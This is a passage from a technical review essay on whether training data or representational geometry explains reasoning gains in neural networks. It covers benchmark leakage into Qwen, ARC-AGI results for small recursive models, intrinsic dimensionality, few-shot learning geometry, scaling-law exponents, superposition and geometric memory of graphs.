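Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the tests had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems exactly on a test published after the model's release.

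The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, and trained the Qwen model on those. Correct rewards improved its accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its ability. This suggests that the random rewards had been helping the model recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers where the network switches to recall, but it assumes that any question a model answers correctly only after training must have leaked.

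Leaked tests may not explain everything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, although only on two types of task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, which fits Wang and colleagues' result with no reward. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, but concludes that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

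The same concern applies to *LIMO* and *s1*, which used a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 32 billion parameters, and two of the same tests. Muennighoff and colleagues removed test problems from their fine-tuning data but could not control the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, though they did not examine the larger model. Still, leaks are unlikely to account for all of LIMO's gains. On a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, its score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the fine-tuning data contained no Chinese problems.

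### Small networks with no pretraining

Training a network from scratch avoids the problem of hidden pretraining. Two networks trained this way drew attention in 2025 for their scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests devised by François Chollet. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

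*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. It has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, which take turns updating the network's internal state. After a burst of these updates, HRM produces a draft answer and a score that determines whether it stops. If it continues, the next burst starts from the current state.

The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, simplifies this design. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, used a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. The updates, as given in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), amount to

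z ← f(z, y + x)

y ← f(y, z),

where x represents the puzzle, y the current answer and z the intermediate work. The network f updates z several times, uses the result to update y once, and then repeats the whole cycle. Reusing the same two layers gives TRM many steps of computation with very few parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, ahead of most language models at the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

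### What produced the gains?

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM had scored 41% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but it scored 32% on hidden ones and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

HRM's two-module design mattered little. An ordinary Transformer of the same size scored within about 5 points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. Repeated refinement mattered much more. One round raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds roughly doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refining during training. When both had to answer in a single pass, a network trained with many rounds still scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement.

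This is good evidence that a training method can improve reasoning without new data, since both networks saw the same puzzles and the gain was large. The result is weaker evidence about geometry, because ARC Prize did not measure the networks' representations and refinement also adds computation.

The "thousand examples" were 960 puzzles. HRM's developers rotated, flipped or recoloured each one to make up to 1,000 versions, giving HRM up to 960,000 to learn from. It did almost as well with 300 versions of each puzzle, and with 30, or about 29,000 in total, it came within 4% of its best performance. A rotated puzzle contains no new rule, but the network learns from it that the rule does not depend on direction. If the architecture already treated all directions alike, the rotated copies would be unnecessary. The extra data therefore makes up for a missing inductive bias, which is whatever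 makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data.

The 960 puzzles also included the 400 on which HRM would be tested. This was fair, because HRM trained only on their example pairs, not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, it still scored 31%, so most of its ability came from training on the same puzzles it was tested on. The other 560 puzzles added 10 points, about a quarter of the full score. At test time, HRM receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, without the example pairs, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was not part of its training. In effect, training stores a separate program for each puzzle in the network's parameters.

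In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the original work on TRM left unclear how much of the score came from the architecture and how much from extra computation at test time or assumptions suited to these puzzles.

The best evidence that a suitable inductive bias can replace data comes from a third system, CompressARC. It trains a new network on each puzzle, with no pretraining and no outside data, and favours the solution with the shortest description. ARC Prize lists its score as about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are modest, but each network has only a few pairs of grids to learn from.

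With so few examples, several rules may fit equally well. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which treats the puzzles as images, describes a puzzle whose example pairs do not show whether a red box turns blue when a line passes through it or when a line merely touches it. The network made two guesses, one following each rule. Since the examples fit both rules, the choice between them has to depend on the learner's own biases. The network's biases evidently differ from ours, because it solved some very hard puzzles but failed at some that people find simple.

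Some evidence suggests that HRM's success also depends partly on geometry, specifically on where right and wrong answers lie in its space of internal states. Its refinement should end at a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that a puzzle can have several fixed points, some of which correspond to wrong answers. HRM tends to settle on the first one it reaches, usually the one closest to where it started. Changes based on this analysis substantially improved its performance.

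### Current ARC-AGI scores

These small networks no longer compare well with the best systems. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting to each puzzle during the test. The latter resembles HRM's training on the puzzles it has to solve.

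Large language models have improved just as quickly on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version with no stated rules or goals that launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

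The surrounding software also makes a large difference. Constantin reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, a gain of 37 points with no change to the model's training data or parameters. ARC-AGI scores alone are therefore weak evidence about whether data or geometry matters more.

### How much does a model have to change?

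If pretraining has already supplied most of an ability, fine-tuning should need to change the model only slightly. We can measure this with intrinsic dimensionality, the smallest number of directions in which a model's parameters must be free to move for it to learn a task. Write the parameters after fine-tuning as

θ = θ₀ + P(u),

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters, u is a list of d adjustable numbers, and P turns those numbers into changes to the whole model. Training can then move the parameters in only d directions, however many parameters there are. If A(d) is the accuracy the model reaches and τ is a chosen target, the intrinsic dimensionality is the smallest d for which A(d) ≥ τ.

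Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimated this number in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses less computation. LoRA leaves each table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the thinnest version has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models on school mathematics problems, using LoRA at many different sizes, and recorded the smallest size that reached the target. They used the same problems throughout, with solutions written in 14 different styles.

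| Style of solution (4-billion-parameter model) | Adjustable numbers needed | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7.2% |
| Short explanation | 3.9 million | 32.6% |
| Short explanation with two irrelevant steps | 533 million | 26.3% |
| Explanation of any length | 2.1 million | 42.0% |
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46.2% |

Good reasoning steps made the task much easier to fit, even though they gave the model more text to reproduce. Across the 14 styles, lower intrinsic dimensionality went with higher accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.75 for one with 1 billion. The length of the solutions predicted accuracy poorly. The pattern also held on a set of puzzles about counting shapes, rotating cubes and continuing number sequences, though the researchers compared only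 four styles there. On these puzzles, giving the answer alone worked best and also needed the fewest adjustable numbers.

The correlation is partly to be expected. If a style of solution teaches the model badly, the model will need a larger adapter to reach the same accuracy in training and will probably also do worse on new problems. But the study does show that the content of the solutions can matter a great deal when their number stays the same. Replacing half of the short explanations with incorrect ones raised the intrinsic dimensionality from 3.9 million to 2,730 million and cut accuracy by 12 points. This seems to conflict with *s1*, where nearly half of the solutions were wrong. The results may differ because *s1* used harder problems and a much stronger model, so a solution with a wrong answer could still show a useful approach.

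These results suggest why a thousand examples might be enough for a pretrained model. If training has to move the model in only a few directions, a small dataset may be enough to determine them. Prasad and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the style of the solutions but not the number of them.

Intrinsic dimensionality also differs from effective dimension in that it describes the geometry of a network's parameters, not its representations. A small change to the parameters could substantially rearrange the representations, and a large change could barely affect them. We therefore have to look at the representations themselves to connect their geometry with the number of examples a network needs.

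## Why would geometry change the number of examples needed?

A pretrained network can learn something new without changing its representations, by applying a simple rule to the representations of a few examples. How well this works depends on how those representations are arranged. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) derived a formula for the expected error, which shows when better geometry can replace additional examples.

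### Learning a category from a few photographs

The researchers started with ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and left its parameters unchanged. They tested it on pairs of categories it had not been trained on, such as coatis and numbats. They averaged the representations of a few coati photographs to make a prototype, did the same for the numbats, and assigned each new photograph to the nearer prototype.

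Across all the pairs, this rule was right 98.6% of the time with five photographs of each category and 92.0% with one. With random parameters instead of trained ones, it was right about 56% of the time with five photographs, where guessing gives 50%. The number of new examples was the same, so the trained representations made the difference. But the network had needed a large collection of other photographs to learn them.

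All the possible photographs of coatis form a cloud of points, and so do those of numbats. For two clouds a and b, the formula uses these quantities:

- m is the number of examples of each category.
- R² is the mean squared distance of a cloud's points from their own centre.
- S, the separation, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R² for cloud a.
- k is the effective dimension of cloud a. In ResNet-50 it was typically about 35, although each representation has 2,048 numbers.
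- V, the signal-noise overlap, is S times the share of a cloud's variance that lies along the line joining the centres.

Leaving out some smaller terms, the signal-to-noise ratio for cloud a is

ratio = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mk) + V_b/m + V_a).

The predicted error is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds this ratio. A ratio of 1 gives an error of 16%, a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%, and a ratio of 3 gives 0.1%.

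Effective dimension matters through the term 1/(mk). A prototype made from a few examples misses the true centre of its cloud by a random offset, and a new photograph has its own random offset from that centre. If the two offsets line up, they distort the comparison of distances. This happens often when the cloud varies in only a few directions. With many directions, two random offsets are nearly always close to right angles, so they barely distort the comparison.

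Suppose that the clouds are the same size and that none of their variation lies along the line between the centres. The second part of the numerator and both overlap terms are then zero, which leaves

ratio = ½ × S / √(1/(mk)) = ½ × S × √(mk).

The number of examples and the effective dimension appear only as a product under the square root, so doubling the dimension has the same effect as doubling the examples. Separation, S, has a larger effect because it is outside the square root, so doubling it has the same effect as using four times as many examples. Since S is a squared distance, moving the centres twice as far apart has the same effect as using 16 times as many examples.

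For instance, if the centres are half a radius apart, S is 0.25. With an effective dimension of 64 and one example of each category, the ratio is ½ × 0.25 × 8 = 1, which gives an error of 16%. The error falls to 2.3% with four examples of each category, or with one example if either the effective dimension is 256 or the centres are 0.71 of a radius apart.

### Errors that more examples cannot remove

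In the full formula, V_a is the only noise term not divided by m, because it comes from the new photograph rather than the prototypes. If coatis vary a lot in the direction that distinguishes them from numbats, some coatis will fall on the wrong side even when both prototypes are perfect. As m grows, the ratio therefore levels off at ½ × S/√V_a.

The table gives the predicted errors for the same two clouds, first without overlap and then with 4% of each cloud's variance along the line between the centres.

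| Examples of each category | Error without overlap | Error with 4% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11% |

A small overlap makes additional examples much less useful. Going from 4 examples to 16 nearly eliminates the errors when there is no overlap, but removes only about a quarter of them when there is. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) describes a related theory in which the error due to dimension also fades as examples accumulate, while the error due to overlap remains.

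This limit applies to the prototype rule, which uses only the centres of the clouds. A max-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so it also accounts for how the clouds vary. With enough examples, it can reach zero error if a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Sorscher and colleagues found that the two rules did about equally well up to roughly eight examples, after which the max-margin classifier was better. The geometry therefore sets a firm limit only for a particular learning rule, and further training could change the geometry itself.

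The formula also explains why a network can recognize one category much better than another. When the network had to distinguish two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, it recognized 87% of photographs of the first but only 44% of the second, which is worse than guessing. The prototype of a more varied category tends to be farther from that category's centre, so new members of the category are often closer to the other prototype. This bias shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of examples per category.

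The predictions closely matched the measured errors in artificial networks and in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. But the geometric property that matters most varies between systems, so no single measure is likely to predict how many examples every network needs. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that separation explained the differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex, while effective dimension explained the differences between most layers of artificial networks.

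### From categories to rules

Telling a coati from a numbat is classification, which requires no chain of inferences. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) applies the theory to a task closer to reasoning, based on a simplified version of an intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. The network receives a row of three panels that follows a rule, such as "all the objects have the same shape", and has to choose which of two other rows follows the same rule.

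The researchers trained four architectures on rows that followed 35 rules and tested them on five other rules. A network's answer was the row whose representation was closer to the sample row's, so it had to recognize an unfamiliar rule from one example. On one set of trials, the best architecture, which was designed for this kind of problem, had an error rate of 26.8%, compared with 27.0% for people.

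The signal-to-noise formula accurately predicted the errors of all four architectures on the new rules. Separation was the main reason some kinds of rule were harder than others. Effective dimension was not consistently related to difficulty, and in two of the architectures the easiest kind of rule had the lowest dimension.

This is good evidence that the theory extends beyond recognizing objects. But Shang and colleagues measured the geometry of each new rule from many rows that followed it. The formula therefore explains why a network with a given geometry succeeds or fails, but it doesn't predict what geometry the network will have for an unfamiliar rule. The task also requires only recognizing that two rows share a rule, so it provides little evidence about problems in which later steps build on earlier ones.

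Separation and dimension were also hard to change independently. As training pushed the rules apart, the representations of all the rules, including the new ones, shrank to about 35 dimensions, the number of rules in training. In the simple formula, halving the effective dimension cancels a 41% increase in S. Anyone who uses the formula as a training objective has to balance separation and dimension.

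### When high dimension hurts

High dimension is not always an advantage. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, contrast learning a new category with keeping many familiar ones apart. For the second task, they ask how many clouds a flat boundary can divide into two arbitrary groups. The number per unit in the layer is roughly

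(1 + 1/r²)/k,

where r is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance between centres, and k is again a measure of its dimension, defined slightly differently. Halving the dimension doubles the number of categories that the layer can handle. So compact, low-dimensional clouds suit a network that has to sort many things it already knows, while high-dimensional ones suit a network that has to learn new things quickly.

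The number of examples needed also depends on the learning method. Averaging examples into a prototype works well in high dimensions because random differences cancel out. A learner that copies the label of the most similar stored example benefits much less. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that it needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension before it outperforms prototypes, because the nearest stored example in a high-dimensional space is usually far away. An influential explanation of scaling laws is based on the same problem.

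### Scaling exponents and the dimension of data

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) attribute the exponents in scaling laws to d, the number of dimensions of the surface on which a network arranges its inputs. This surface may be curved, and d describes all the data together, whereas k describes the spread of a single category.

Suppose a network has to learn the height of a smooth landscape over a two-dimensional square, and it approximates the landscape with flat, tilted tiles. With four times as many tiles, each is half as wide. Because the landscape curves away from each flat tile, the error in height is proportional to the square of the tile's width, so it falls to a quarter. The loss is the squared error, so it falls to a sixteenth. The loss is therefore inversely proportional to the number of tiles raised to an exponent of 2.

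With d dimensions, tiles of width s number about s^(−d), while the loss is still proportional to s⁴. If each parameter pays for about one tile, then for N parameters

loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to data. If D training examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that interpolates smoothly between the examples has a loss roughly proportional to D^(−4/d), provided it has plenty of parameters.

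| Dimension | Exponent | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 16 | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

A geometry that reduced the dimension would save more data the further the network had to improve. Cutting the loss to a sixteenth takes about 65,000 times the data in 16 dimensions, but 256 times in 8. A method that lowers only the constant in a scaling law reduces the data needed by the same factor at every scale. If geometry could change the exponent, the multipliers measured in small experiments would therefore greatly understate how much it matters.

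The theory works well in artificial settings. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated the dimension of the students' representations from the distances between neighbouring points, and the estimate closely matched the value implied by the exponent. Bahri and colleagues found the same for the amount of data. The relation was less clear in their experiments on real photographs.

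It is also uncertain how much a network's designer can change the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan expect the best architectures to have the lowest dimension. But they note that Transformers and an older architecture, the LSTM, have similar exponents on the same text, which suggests that the exponent depends mostly on the data. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to photographs changed the exponent substantially, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. Learning still has some effect, since trained representations had noticeably better exponents than random ones.

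The theory does not fit language models well. Sharma and Kaplan took an exponent of 0.076 for model size from the 2020 scaling law, which implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The theory allows for this mismatch because the exponent can exceed 4/d when a task has a simple structure. But the corrected Chinchilla law has an exponent of about 0.35, which implies only 11 or 12 dimensions and widens the gap considerably. Sharma and Kaplan also measured about 7 dimensions within a single passage of text, so one number may not describe the geometry of language.

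In an experiment especially relevant to reasoning, they added together the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The combined task had nine inputs, but the exponent was close to what the six-input teacher would give alone, apparently because the students learned the two parts separately. By the formula, halving the loss on a task made of ten separate three-dimensional parts takes 1.7 times as many parameters, compared with about 181 times as many if the task is treated as a single 30-dimensional problem.

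If the same holds for data, a network that represents the parts of a problem separately could need far fewer examples. But the teachers' outputs were just added together, so these parts did not interact. In a mathematical proof or a computer program, each step depends on the ones before it. The theory also assumes that similar inputs have similar answers, but a small change to a mathematics problem can change its answer completely.

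### Superposition

Language models have to represent far more words and concepts than they have dimensions. They can do this by superposition, in which the directions for different features overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this overlap explains why larger models have a lower loss.

They used a toy model adapted from one by Anthropic. Each input is a list of thousands of features, nearly all of them zero, and some features occur much more often than others, like words in a language. The model compresses the list into a vector with far fewer entries, then tries to reconstruct the list from that vector. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width, w. Each feature has its own direction in the w-dimensional space, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

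When superposition is weak, the model gives the most frequent features directions at right angles and ignores the rest. The loss comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1, the loss falls as 1/w^(a−1). The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

When superposition is strong, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. Reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, and the error grows with the square of that cosine.

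The average squared overlap falls as 1/w because the squares of a unit vector's w coordinates add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared coordinate is 1/w on average. Its overlap with another unit vector is its coordinate along that vector, so the average squared overlap is also 1/w. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss from interference, largely regardless of how often each feature occurs.

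No arrangement of the directions can lower this average much. For n directions in w dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (n − w)/(w(n − 1)), the Welch bound. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.00098, while random directions give 0.00100. Geometry can still help by giving common features more room than rare ones, but it cannot make all the features interfere much less at once.

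### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the table of weights that a model uses to score possible next tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/w, as predicted. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/w^(0.91 ± 0.04). The Chinchilla results imply a similar exponent of 0.88.

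The match is impressive for such a simple model, but it does not show that interference causes most of the loss. Wider language models usually have more layers too, and extra layers could lower the loss at a similar rate. Tokens are also just the easiest features to count, and a model's representations of ideas or intermediate results might behave differently.

This law describes how loss depends on the model's width. The toy model trains on newly generated inputs at every step, so it never runs out of data, and Liu and colleagues say that they did not study how loss depends on dataset size. In the usual scaling law, less interference would have the same effect as a larger model, reducing the term for limited model size and leaving the term for limited data unchanged. By the earlier calculation from the corrected Chinchilla law, even a model of unlimited size would reduce the data needed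 by a factor of only about 7, so better superposition could not reduce it further unless it also changed how the model learns from data.

The toy model and the experiments with scarce data also suggest different training methods. Strong weight decay pushes rare features out of the toy model, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition instead. But Kim and colleagues got their best results from a small dataset with about 30 times the usual weight decay. Both may be right, because a model can overfit when it sees the same text repeatedly but not when it has an endless supply of new data.

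### When the width law fails

Even in the toy model, Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls faster than 1/w when feature frequencies fall off very steeply (*a* above about 1.5). For token frequencies, *a* is close to 1, so this exception to the 1/w law may not matter for language models.

A minimum width matters more. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that a narrow model leaves some features out altogether, even when all of them are equally common. Representing a feature adds interference, while ignoring it costs a fixed amount, so it is worth representing every feature only if the model is wide enough. If an input has E active features on average out of n, the critical width is proportional to

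E × log(n/E).

With 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265, multiplied by a constant of order one. Below the critical width, adding width helps only a little, and how much depends on the statistics of the data. Above it, the loss falls as 1/w.

Uneven feature frequencies raise the critical width, because the model represents rare features last. They also lower the loss, because common features get more room and have less interference. Guo and colleagues derived these results for moderately uneven frequencies, and they too did not consider the loss from a finite dataset.

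Above the critical width, the loss also grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. An input with twice as many active features therefore needs nearly four times the width to keep the loss the same. If difficult problems require a model to represent more facts and intermediate results at once, interference would affect difficult problems more than easy ones. Nobody has tested this prediction in language models.

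Reasoning also requires computing new features, as well as storing features and reading them back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about certain families of logical tasks, in which the answer depends on a few true-or-false inputs. For these tasks, a network with a fixed number of layers needs more width to compute the answers than a single layer needs to store them. A model may therefore have room for all the relevant facts but lack the capacity to combine them in one pass.

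## Which inferences can be read off the geometry, and which need step-by-step work?

If training has arranged its representations well, a network that cannot combine facts in a single pass may still be able to answer some questions by comparing two vectors, much as someone with a map can see that two towns are close without tracing the roads between them. Other questions take several steps, however well the representations are arranged.

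### Two ways to store the same facts

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a network can memorize facts that link pairs of items. The facts form a graph, in which the items are nodes and the facts are the links between them. During training, the network receives one node and has to predict a node linked to it.

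In associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector φ(u), and a separate table of weights, W, records the links. The network's score for v as a neighbour of u is

score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v),

which is high only for pairs that appeared together in training. The vectors are just labels, so the distances between them mean nothing.

In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the links. In the simplest version,

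score(u, v) = φ(u) · φ(v).

This dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. For vectors of a given length, it is highest when they point the same way. Suppose the network learns that A is linked to B, and B to C. It might place the three vectors, each of length 1, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The linked pairs score 0.87, while A and C score 0.50, although they never appeared together. A node from an unrelated part of the graph, at right angles to all three, scores 0. The arrangement therefore places A nearer to C than to the unrelated node, a fact that was not in any single training example.

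Geometric memory probably has drawbacks too. Its answers are approximate, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that it could lead a model to produce false links between items that lie close together. Editing one fact may also alter others, because the facts share vectors.

### The path-star task

To test whether such an arrangement helps with reasoning, the researchers used graphs in which many separate paths lead from a central root, each to its own leaf. One had 10,000 paths with five nodes each beyond the root, or about 50,000 nodes.

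The model memorizes every link in the graph, in both directions, one pair at a time. It also trains on 75% of the paths, where it receives a leaf and must write out the path from the root to that leaf. The test uses the leaves of the remaining paths. The model has seen every link on these paths, but has not seen any of these paths in full.

The first node after the root is hard to predict because there are 10,000 candidates, and the model can identify the right one only by working back from the leaf. After that, each node has only one possible continuation. With associative memory, the model would have to look up the leaf's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on, before writing anything. Training gives little guidance, because a model that has learned three of the four lookups predicts the first node no better than one that has learned none. The time needed to find the right sequence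 of operations should therefore grow exponentially with the length of the path. Yao and colleagues found similar growth in the data needed for longer chains of facts.

The models still succeeded, with accuracy as high as 100% on the held-out paths, compared with 0.01% for guessing the first node. They also learned to name the first node when the researchers trained them on that node alone. Mamba, an architecture without Transformers' attention mechanism, succeeded too.

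In the trained models, the vectors of a leaf and the first node on its path were closer together than the vectors of nodes on different paths. This suggests that the model can find the first node in one step instead of several, by comparing the leaf's vector with those of the root's neighbours and choosing the best match.

The best evidence that the arrangement matters comes from a run in which the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values. The same Transformer, trained on the same data, failed even after 50,000 passes, whereas it succeeded when training could rearrange the vectors. The comparison isn't perfect, since freezing the vectors also removes a large share of the model's adjustable parameters.

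The model still needed data as well as geometry. It trained on thousands of example paths, and it failed on the large graphs when it memorized the links in only one direction. On a harder graph, where the paths kept branching, accuracy was lower but still above chance when the test covered branches that contained no training paths.

### Why would a network build a map?

Nothing in the training seems to require such an arrangement. The same clusters appeared in models that learned only the individual links, so practice at finding paths isn't needed to produce them. The network also had enough room to store the links without clustering. The researchers estimate that a network with vectors of about 400 numbers can store roughly 400², or 160,000, links in a lookup table, and the graph with 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 links, counting both directions.

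A lookup table is also quicker to learn. On small graphs, a wide network learned a lookup table in two training updates, while the geometry took 100 or more. The geometry doesn't store the graph much more compactly, either. A lookup table's size depends on the number of links and a geometric memory's size on the number of nodes, but a path-star graph has almost equal numbers of each.

Even with the dot product, a network with enough dimensions can store the links correctly without bringing distant nodes together or learning anything about longer distances. For example, it could give A, B and C the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each linked pair would score 1, and A and C would score 0.

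Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the graph's adjacency matrix, A, a table with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying A by itself gives the number of two-link routes between each pair, and A¹⁰ gives the number of ten-link routes. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values across the nodes that multiplying by A only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Multiplying by A ten times rescales the pattern by the tenth power of its eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 2 therefore counts twice as much as one with an eigenvalue of 1 over a single link, but 1,024 times as much over ten links.

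So the strongest patterns in a table of direct links are also the ones that describe relations between distant nodes. A network that keeps those patterns and drops the weaker ones will have a rough map of the whole graph, even if it was trained only on pairs of neighbours.

The researchers observed this in a very simple network, with one vector per node and nothing else. When the nodes formed a ring, the network used only two of its 100 dimensions, enough to lay the nodes out in a circle. Early in training, each update shrank all the patterns, the weak ones fastest. The shrinking stopped soonest for the strongest patterns, so those survived. The researchers support this account with experiments and a partial proof.

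This explains how a map can arise from local links, but not why a Transformer learns a map rather than a lookup table, because the simple network cannot store an ordinary lookup table. Its maps were also tidier than the Transformers' maps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that Transformers mix the two kinds of memory, which would leave room to improve their geometry.

### Some graphs produce a map and others do not

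Memorizing links does not always produce a useful geometry. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small Transformers to name a valid next node in 60-node graphs. All the models learned this almost perfectly. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between the distance between two nodes in the graph and the distance between their last-layer representations.

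| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain with one-way links | 0.04 |
| Ring with one-way links | 0.04 |
| Random graph with three links per node | 0.33 |
| Small-world graph | 0.63 |

A small-world graph starts as a ring in which each node links to its four nearest neighbours. A fifth of the links then move to random nodes, which creates some long-distance shortcuts.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences largely to symmetry, but their own results suggest that it is not the main factor. They argue that if nodes are interchangeable, as they are on a ring, many different arrangements solve the task equally well, and nothing in training favours the one that matches the graph. Yet before any links move, the small-world graph is perfectly regular, with 120 symmetries, and its correlation is already 0.56. The random graphs have no symmetries, and their correlation reaches only 0.33.

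The researchers also discuss overlap between neighbourhoods, which seems a better explanation. In the regular version of the small-world graph, two adjacent nodes share two of their four neighbours. Since the model has to make similar predictions for both, training pushes their representations together. In a one-way chain or ring, no two nodes have the same successor, so training does not push their representations together in this way.

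The ring's low score may also be partly due to the measure. On a one-way ring of 60 nodes, the next node is one step away, but getting back takes 59. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot match both figures. However, Reddy and colleagues report that rings and chains also scored well below the other graphs when the links ran both ways.

This conflicts with the maps of rings that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found, and differences in training may be part of the reason. One of their comparisons changed only the starting size of a network's vectors, keeping the facts and architecture the same. The network learned a ring geometrically when the vectors started small, but learned a pure lookup table when they started large. Raising the learning rate or the weight decay in the second case brought the geometry back.

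Extra capacity does not reliably help. When Reddy and colleagues widened the representations from 32 to 256 dimensions, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.28 for the random graphs and stayed at about 0.64 for the small-world graphs.

Some facts have no larger structure to discover. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had a one-layer Transformer memorize random pairings of subjects with attributes. The vector for each subject became a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the rest of the network learned to select the requested attribute. Given suitable vectors for a completely new set of facts, the network could answer questions about them with no further training. This is an efficient way to store facts, but because the pairings were random, knowing some of them gave the network no basis for inferring others.

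### Working out who is taller

Relations such as "taller than" put all the items in one order, so if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Psychologists call this transitive inference. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that people and networks have two ways of making this inference, which produce opposite patterns of errors.

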